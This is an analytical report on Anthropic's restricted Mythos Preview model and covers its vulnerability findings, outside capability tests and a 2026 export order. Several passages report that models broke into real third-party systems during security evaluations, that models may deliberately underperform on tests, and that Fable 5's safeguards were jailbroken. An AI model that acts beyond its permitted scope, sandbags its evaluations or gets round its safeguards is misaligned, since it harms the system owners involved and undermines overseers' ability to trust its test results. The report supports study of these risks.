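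flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a harsh critique that accuses Anthropic of hype, makes much of the small scale of this test and notes that an ordinary fuzzer (a program that feeds software random inputs) tries 250 cases in a millisecond. That comparison is mistaken. A fuzzer looks for crashes, and in this test the model already had the crashes and had to build attacks from them. The complaint about publicity has more to it, because the headline number hid how few flaws were involved. The test is good evidence of a large jump in reliability at one stage of an attack. For a complete attack on a protected browser, readers in April had a sentence of description and a hash.

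### Sealed findings and deadlines

Anthropic published 15 hashes with the red-team report. The items they covered included two browser attacks, a smartphone lock-screen bypass and three reports on cryptography libraries. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it. That limit combined the usual 90-day deadline with up to 45 more days for users to install a patch.

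Anthropic's dashboard, opened on 22 May, extended the method to thousands of findings. According to Anthropic, each sealed document contains a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings at the time of sealing. Once the secrecy period ends, outsiders can therefore check both whether Anthropic knew of the flaw and whether the model had exaggerated it. Anthropic marks the findings it withdraws and never removes a hash, so outsiders can count its retractions.

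The security company VulnCheck (2026) checked the ledger about five months into the programme. Anthropic had by then withdrawn 245 of the 2,736 findings, or 9%. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and seals them again, so this figure is not an error rate. In June, VulnCheck had found that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. The ledger also left out the FreeBSD flaw, the only one Anthropic had identified by number in April, though it was on the dashboard by November. Such checks are useful, but they cover only what Anthropic chooses to seal, and most candidates were not in the ledger.

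Anthropic planned to have the model and then a human contractor check each unfixed flaw before reporting it privately to the maintainer. In April, it said that contractors validated every report before it was sent. By 22 May, it had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports (71%) without the contractor's check, explaining that maintainers had asked for these direct reports. In November the share was 63%, and Anthropic warned on the dashboard that direct reports might contain false positives. Skipping the check warns maintainers sooner, but leaves them to identify any false positives themselves.

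### Repairs and the load on maintainers

Anthropic said that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. No public list supports that total, though individual partners gave figures. Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

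Anthropic tracks its own work on open-source software separately, and those results are less encouraging. The table compares the May counts, which The Decoder (2026) reported in full, with the latest counts on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
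| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patches known to Anthropic | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Over those 164 days, total reports rose by about 21 a day and total patches by about three. Reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell, which also suggests that they were struggling to keep up. The counts are inexact because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory, and it removed many duplicates before the November count. The figures also cover other Claude models, so they don't isolate Mythos Preview's contribution.

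Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches in May: most reports were less than 90 days old, it was probably undercounting patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation can't fully account for the November figures. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports sent by May, about three in five of those reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months.

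Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Slower reporting protects maintainers from overload, but it also leaves confirmed flaws unreported for longer. In May, Anthropic had 827 serious confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported.

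Most of the programme's money went towards finding flaws. Anthropic promised $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June the Linux Foundation started Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among about 20 founding members. A shared response team addresses the shortage more directly than giving more organisations a bug-finding model.

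Organisations that could repair their own code patched flaws much faster, even with a weaker model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product based on the publicly available Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. These were probably easier cases on average, since the customers owned the code and did not have to persuade a volunteer to fix it. Still, this suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs held many defenders back more than the lack of access to Mythos Preview.

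### Who gets defended first

The essay on Schneier on Security credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly and treats its decision to withhold the model as a sign of seriousness. It mainly objects that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If Anthropic overlooks the software that runs a hospital or a power station, the people harmed will have had no say in the choice.

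The essay also gives a technical reason to doubt the selection of partners. Language models work best on material that resembles their training data, such as Linux and the major browsers. They will probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls or a regional bank's own software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the expertise the model lacks, but most defenders with that expertise were outside the programme. The essay therefore recommends funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits and compulsory publication of aggregate results. Nobody outside Anthropic had the data to test the prediction in April, but it is a good reason to choose some partners for specialist knowledge and not only for size.

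Anthropic had a clear reason for its choice of partners, since a repair to a common operating system or browser protects everyone who installs it, including organisations that never had access to the model. But the eleven named partners were all American, and the original confidentiality rule barred them from sharing what they learned outside the group. Computing reported critics' warnings that this left smaller organisations exposed. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* described similar pressure from financial regulators, most of whom were outside the programme.

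Anthropic addressed some of these concerns. It relaxed the confidentiality rule in May, and on 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including providers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by that measure still favours large providers. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members, the programme would have covered at most about 0.2% of them.

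In April, the company suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the long term. In October, it was still choosing users itself, through a verification programme that had three levels of access and absorbed the existing Glasswing members.

The case for a head start still holds. Publishing the model in April would have given it to criminals on the same day as overstretched maintainers, and vendors such as Mozilla used their early access to remove flaws that attackers could otherwise have found. The benefit depended on how quickly each defender could make repairs. Two months was enough for well-staffed vendors to do a great deal, but it was often too short for volunteer projects, and extending it would have helped them only if somebody also supplied the labour. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months of June,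 so it could not have extended the head start for long.

### Whether the restriction held

A head start also requires keeping everyone else from using the model, and Anthropic failed to do that. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from what it knew of the company's habits. According to Fortune (2026), the group had used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, though it had reportedly not carried out any cyberattacks.

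Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The statement does not make clear whether its own monitoring had noticed the group. The group appears to have used a hosted model rather than stolen the weights, a theft Anthropic could not have undone by closing an account. But the incident exposed a weakness in the design, because Anthropic had switched off automatic blocking for its trusted users. An intruder who got past the access controls therefore faced fewer obstacles than a customer of a public model with working safeguards would have.

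METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned about this kind of problem in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected to safety policies that concentrate on tests just before release. Outsiders can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model can take harmful actions during training or internal use. Training is also harder to undo than release. A developer can withdraw an online service, but someone may steal the weights as long as the developer keeps them. METR therefore recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, stronger security and monitoring, and public rules for handling unreleased models.

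Anthropic followed part of this advice. Before making an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February, it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, for signs that the model might damage internal systems. Staff then used the model for six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic also published a system card, although it was not selling the model, and a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) with a threat model for harm that the model itself might cause. The system card's seven-page chapter on cybersecurity describes test results and safeguards, but has no comparable account of how outsiders might obtain the model and what they could then do.

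Later disclosures supported METR's concern about models under test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security evaluations built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, a January 2026 case involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

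## What outside tests of Mythos Preview showed, and what such tests measure

Nearly all the evidence Anthropic published in April came from its own staff and contractors. The first substantial outside test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos Preview, and AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement.

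### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these tasks test specific skills in isolation, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence.

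AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts inside the network with no passwords and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how it would do against industrial equipment.

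The simulated network was an easy target in some important ways, since it had no active defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but AISI could not yet say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

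Other evidence suggests that defenders would make a considerable difference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice published shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, found attacks by the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of test networks, found that leading systems' results varied greatly from run to run, and that the systems struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in and left warning signs when defences were active. Three completions in ten is therefore a poor estimate of the model's chances against a company whose staff are watching the network, though it is better evidence about an organisation where nobody is watching.

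### GPT-5.5 and the version AISI had tested

On 30 April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Of the two companies' previous models, GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the expert tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

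The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error, and AISI's figure for Mythos Preview had fallen by more than that gap since 13 April, from 73% to 68.6%. The difference in completed attacks is even less informative, because two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would differ by at least one completion in about four out of five such comparisons.

OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, so The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution, or that a shortage of computing capacity might explain the slow rollout. The result weakens the case for withholding. On the tasks AISI had tested, attackers had a substitute within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement, so withholding Mythos Preview after that could prevent little harm of this kind. AISI, like Anthropic, saw hacking skill as a by-product of general progress, so more rivals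 were likely to follow. By August, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the ability to break into a weakly defended company network autonomously was no longer limited to a few closed models.

However, AISI had tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved during development, rather than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* identified as the one partners had received.

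| Model | AISI's report | Company network completed | Industrial range completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 13 April | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The newer checkpoint was probably better than GPT-5.5, but ten attempts are too few to measure by how much. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions on the company network about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed the industrial range, which no other model had done, and this somewhat strengthens the case that it was better. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change an estimate of what the best models can do. Readers of a test report therefore need to know which version was tested, as well as the model's commercial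 name.

AISI's tests also did not focus on writing complete working exploits, the ability that Anthropic had given as a main reason for the restriction. ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, comes closer to testing this. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone whom organisations pay to attack their systems), Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 on only one or two. After April, attackers had little need for Mythos Preview to get into a poorly defended office network, but it would still have helped them write a new browser exploit.

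Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They accept that withholding a model can gain time against particular attacks on particular products, but think it gains less against hacking ability in general, the usual subject of the policy debate.

### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores against release dates. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

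Epoch AI gave two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some of the comparisons used the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score, so a stronger model could not score much higher. Newer, harder tests, including ExploitBench, revealed the gap.

The seven-month figure also gives a rough idea of how much time Anthropic might gain. If progress had stayed on trend, the leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, and the full interval gives a range of July 2026 to May 2027. Rivals can also beat the trend, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, so the real delay could be shorter. The index's reliability depends on the tests in it, and some of the scores come from developers' own reports. Anthropic built only one of the four benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, so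 the lead is unlikely to be an artefact of the company's own testing.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. It knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve, so it looked at flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits had probably also raised spending on the search, and an organisation that spends far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any competent model. Separating the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget would require two models to search the same code with the same budget.

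XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, came closer to a direct comparison. It found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the source code, as The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview found about 92% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 about 88%, though the gap looks larger in XBOW's chart, which gives the results as odds (roughly 11 finds per miss for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5). XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. This supports Epoch AI's suspicion that spending can make up for some of the difference between models.

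The strongest evidence against a large advance came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. The maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* suggests that curl may have had few flaws left to find, unlike Firefox, where the model found far more. In the essay's comments, Stanislav Fort, a founder of the security company AISLE, replied that its system had found six more confirmed flaws in curl after the maintainers had dealt with the one from Mythos Preview. If so, Mythos Preview missed flaws that were still there. One program is too small a sample for a general verdict, but the case shows that a better overall system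 can find flaws that a stronger model misses.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both save maintainers' time, which was in short supply.

### Attempts to reproduce the findings

AISLE had entered the dispute within days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models, most of them with open weights, the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. One fully worked out the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security comes more from the system around the model, and the expertise built into it, than from the model itself.

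Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* overstated the results of this work by citing it as a replication of many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. Fort had been more careful, writing that the experiments did not show that open models could find and weaponise the flaw from start to finish, because the models had been given the right piece of code and background about it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the question about OpenBSD hinted at the kind of mistake to look for.

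A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD after the repair. Fort repeated the test on six models and found that only one was right every time about both the flawed and the repaired code. Most of the others reported a flaw whether or not it was there. A model that flags all code as dangerous will detect every flaw, so perfect detection means little without a false-alarm rate.

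Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) was the main rebuttal. For each of the two flaws, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the flaw, running each model eight times. No model fully and correctly identified either flaw. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function that contained the flaw. Two later tests gave the models more help than Semgrep had, but fewer hints than Fort's first attempt had.

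| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The relevant code, with background or hints | Spotted by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No model fully correct | No model fully correct |
| Semgrep | The relevant function | Three commercial models right in every run | No model reliable |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in sections that the model had chosen | Both models, 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
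| Fort, second test | The whole file, with automated checking of the results | 13 of 18 runs across six models | No result claimed |

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both commercially available, with a free coding tool. Both models found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in every run, but had only partial success on two other examples. In the second AISLE test, described in *System Over Model*, Fort used a simple scanner that examined each file in a codebase separately. It correctly did not report the FreeBSD flaw in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired code, a large improvement on the first test. The test cost under $100 in total and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. However, hundreds of candidates passed the automated checks, and Fort's team reviewed only the 30 to 40 most promising. Fort acknowledged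 that the approach would probably miss many harder flaws.

These tests show convincingly that recognising such flaws does not require Mythos Preview. They are weaker evidence about finding flaws from scratch, because every team knew in advance that a flaw existed and, except in the full scans, which file contained it. Semgrep's negative result also has a weakness, because Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs, and a model that succeeds in one run out of a hundred would fail eight times in a row about 92% of the time.

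None of the teams built and ran a complete exploit, so their attempts barely weaken Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model. They do undermine the idea that defenders without access to Mythos Preview could do nothing useful in the meantime. All three companies sell security products and gain if customers believe that good tools matter at least as much as a restricted model. Bruce Schneier, who relied on AISLE's results, apparently advises the company, according to the same essay. These interests are less of a problem because Fort and Semgrep published their raw results, so readers don't have to rely on the companies' word alone.

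### What belongs to the model and what to the harness

When given the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs, but it found the same flaw in all three runs in Vidoc Security's harness. Both results can be valid, because each score reflects the model, the harness and the test together, and changing any one can change the score.

Riegler and colleagues directly tested how much the harness contributes. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and searched it with a very small language model, of 1.2 billion parameters, that runs on an ordinary laptop. The search found all nine flaws when the model ran inside a full pipeline with conventional security tools and hand-built test material. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by making the program crash, though it pointed to two of the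 nine faulty lines. Even in the full pipeline, the model's one credited contribution duplicated something another component had already found, so a report crediting the model with all nine flaws would have been badly misleading.

How well large models perform also depends on their harnesses. Riegler and colleagues cite another team's comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. Performance often depends on people too. Companies that tried Mythos Preview and similar models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

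Scoring can also be wrong. In a separate experiment on whether safeguards hold, an automated judge rated 40% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses as successful attacks, but manual review found no usable harmful content in any of them.

Riegler and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these experiments. The search used one small program, and they had revised the pipeline repeatedly against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. An early version had read the answers from comments in the code. They did not test a larger model, so they do not know whether one would have succeeded without the extra parts. One person did the hand checking in a single pass and did not record individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published rubric rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of responses as harmful, above zero but far below 40%. The experiments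 show that a combined score can mislead, but not how much it misleads for a model like Mythos Preview.

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls the whole system and can predict its behaviour should be responsible for assessing its offensive ability. In their experiment, that was the builder of the harness, because the model alone could do almost nothing. They also argue that none of the roles to which European law assigns AI duties (provider, deployer, distributor and importer) clearly covers someone who builds a harness around another company's model, especially for internal use.

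Riegler and colleagues concede that criminals would ignore such a duty. It is meant for evaluators, companies that build on models, and buyers who publish or rely on capability figures. It would make the reporting of those figures more honest but wouldn't stop any attacker, and Riegler and colleagues still think restrictions on models are necessary. Under the rule, Anthropic would remain responsible for its April results on Mythos Preview because it had built both the model and the harness. A partner using its own tools would have to report separately what the model could do with them. That division is sensible, but it depends on the developer telling the harness builder what it has already tested.

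### Why a developer's result is a lower bound

A capability test shows what a model did with the prompts, tools and effort that the testers gave it. Testers with a better harness or more money may get more out of the same model, so Riegler and colleagues describe a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of how testers elicited it, is only a claim about a test configuration.

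McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much one of these conditions, the token budget, affects results. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt. "Improving" here means gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. On the company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, so more tokens alone would probably have added little, though a better harness still might. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a fixed small budget can understate each new generation's ability by more than the last and make progress look slower than it is.

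AISI accepts this drawback in one of its own measurements. To compare models over the years, it estimates the longest tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026 that length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the cap, so AISI could tell that the model was above the trend but not by how much. AISI wrote in May that it was developing new ranges and adding active defences.

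A test result can be a lower bound on a model's ability only for the task tested. Mythos Preview could take over an undefended network at least some of the time, but its score doesn't show that it could take over one with a security team. Faulty scoring can also put a result above the model's real ability, as happened with the 40% figure. A developer who calls a result a lower bound should therefore name the task and explain how the testers confirmed each success.

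A high score, properly checked, supports caution much more strongly than a low score supports release. A high score shows that the model has at least that much ability, and others may bring out more. Riegler and colleagues admit that this is the best argument for restricting access, even though it conflicts with their own emphasis on systems. If a developer cannot tell how much others will get out of a model, keeping it from most people is a reasonable hedge. A low score may result from testers spending too little or using a poor harness, and some models can deliberately underperform during testing.

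The same uncertainty is a reason for outside testing. A developer's staff share habits and tools, so independent testers may succeed where the staff failed. AISI's work on Mythos Preview also let the public compare Anthropic's claims with results from a body that was not selling the model. But outsiders can test a withheld model only if the developer gives them access, so the developer decides who may check its claims. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and want independent parties to have the resources to test further.

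No test can use unlimited effort, so the useful budget depends on the attacker in the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and results at small budgets about people with little money. A developer worried about a criminal with a few hundred dollars could reasonably be reassured if the model failed in tests that cost several times as much, but the same failures would be little reassurance against a state with its own engineers and computing centres.

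## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to withhold GPT-2 and Mythos Preview themselves, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

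The department allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*, the order was the first known use of export controls to remove AI software, rather than chips or other hardware, from public use.

### A private letter

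US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a single company in a confidential "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national there, the department can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

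The department did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for access by any "foreign person" anywhere in the world until further notice, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. One of the rules he cited concerns technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered citizens of every foreign country, even allies.

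It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. Under the department's 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology without seeing the weights, by training its own model on many answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access. A company that used the models sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the order.

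This kind of letter is poorly suited to a public assessment of risk because the department can act immediately and in secret, without stating its evidence. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, had testified that other agencies did not review the order because such letters do not require it.

### What each side said had happened

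On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that bypassed its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon declined to discuss the matter publicly.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI lead, gave the fullest account from the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. Fortune (2026) and Rozenshtein report his post, and unnamed officials gave Axios further details. Anthropic published its own account, *Statement on the US government directive*, on the day of the order, and people close to the company also spoke to Axios.

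| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak produced | Something close to a working cyber weapon, according to Sacks | A few minor flaws, already known, that other public models could find |
| How much warning the company had | Officials talked to it for hours on Friday and asked it to withdraw the model | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes, without details of the threat |
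| How the company behaved | Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and nobody had objected |
| Why the order covered only these models | No other model had reached the level of Mythos | The same standard would halt new releases across the industry |

The two accounts of Friday can both be largely true. A company that believed a finding was trivial would ask for evidence before shutting down a product, and an official who believed it was grave would see that request as a "lack of seriousness", the phrase a person familiar with the government's thinking used to Axios. Outsiders can't settle who behaved worse, but they are better able to assess the disagreement over what the jailbreak produced, because Anthropic eventually published some test results.

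Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention this code. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

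Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request and judged that it showed ordinary defensive work. CyberScoop reported that she called the restriction "heavy handed". She had advised on an international agreement that controls exports of military and dual-use technology, so her opinion of the order carries some weight, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

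### Two ways to measure the same risk

Both sides argued about marginal risk but measured it differently. Anthropic compared the jailbreak's output with that of other public models and found no difference. The official who spoke to Axios compared the models' capabilities. Because Mythos-level models could do more than any others, the official considered a gap in their safeguards more worrying than the same gap elsewhere, even if nobody had yet used it to get unusual output.

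Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report. If a small, older model can produce the same code, an attacker gains almost nothing by getting it from Fable 5. Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it had, and the experiments on Mythos Preview's findings showed how much a hint can matter. But the demonstration would seem unremarkable even after allowing for substantial hints.

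Amazon's result, like that of any capability test, was a lower bound, so the comparison is much weaker evidence of what the same technique might have produced with more effort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described the workaround as opening up the full abilities of the more advanced model. That would have been a serious failure, and the administration could easily have supported the claim with one output from the jailbroken Fable 5 that other public models could not match, which a trusted reviewer could have examined in private. It made no such example public. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its models.

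A short precautionary pause might still have been reasonable. The model had been public for three days, several companies had raised concerns, and an official with an alarming report could not know on the first evening how serious the problem was. But the order had no end date, and Lutnick set no test for lifting it. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked which evaluations the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had judged those models by the same standard, and what would lead it to restore access.

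More than 100 security professionals also asked the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organised their open letter, which SC Media reports was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories, who included executives from Nvidia, Google and Sophos, argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous.

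This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. If weaker public models could do the same routine security work as Fable 5, as Anthropic maintained, defenders could use those models while Fable 5 was unavailable. But Mythos 5's vetted users were allowed to do work that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Those users lost access to it for at least two weeks because of a reported weakness in safeguards that mostly did not apply to them.

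The order may have included Mythos 5 for a separate reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were worried about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. A partner that passes on its access is a different threat from a member of the public who gets past a filter. The first calls for a stricter list of partners and the second for better filters on Fable 5, and neither fix would address the other threat. Because the letter named neither threat, nobody outside the talks could tell which one the order was meant to address, or when either had been dealt with.

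### How the models came back

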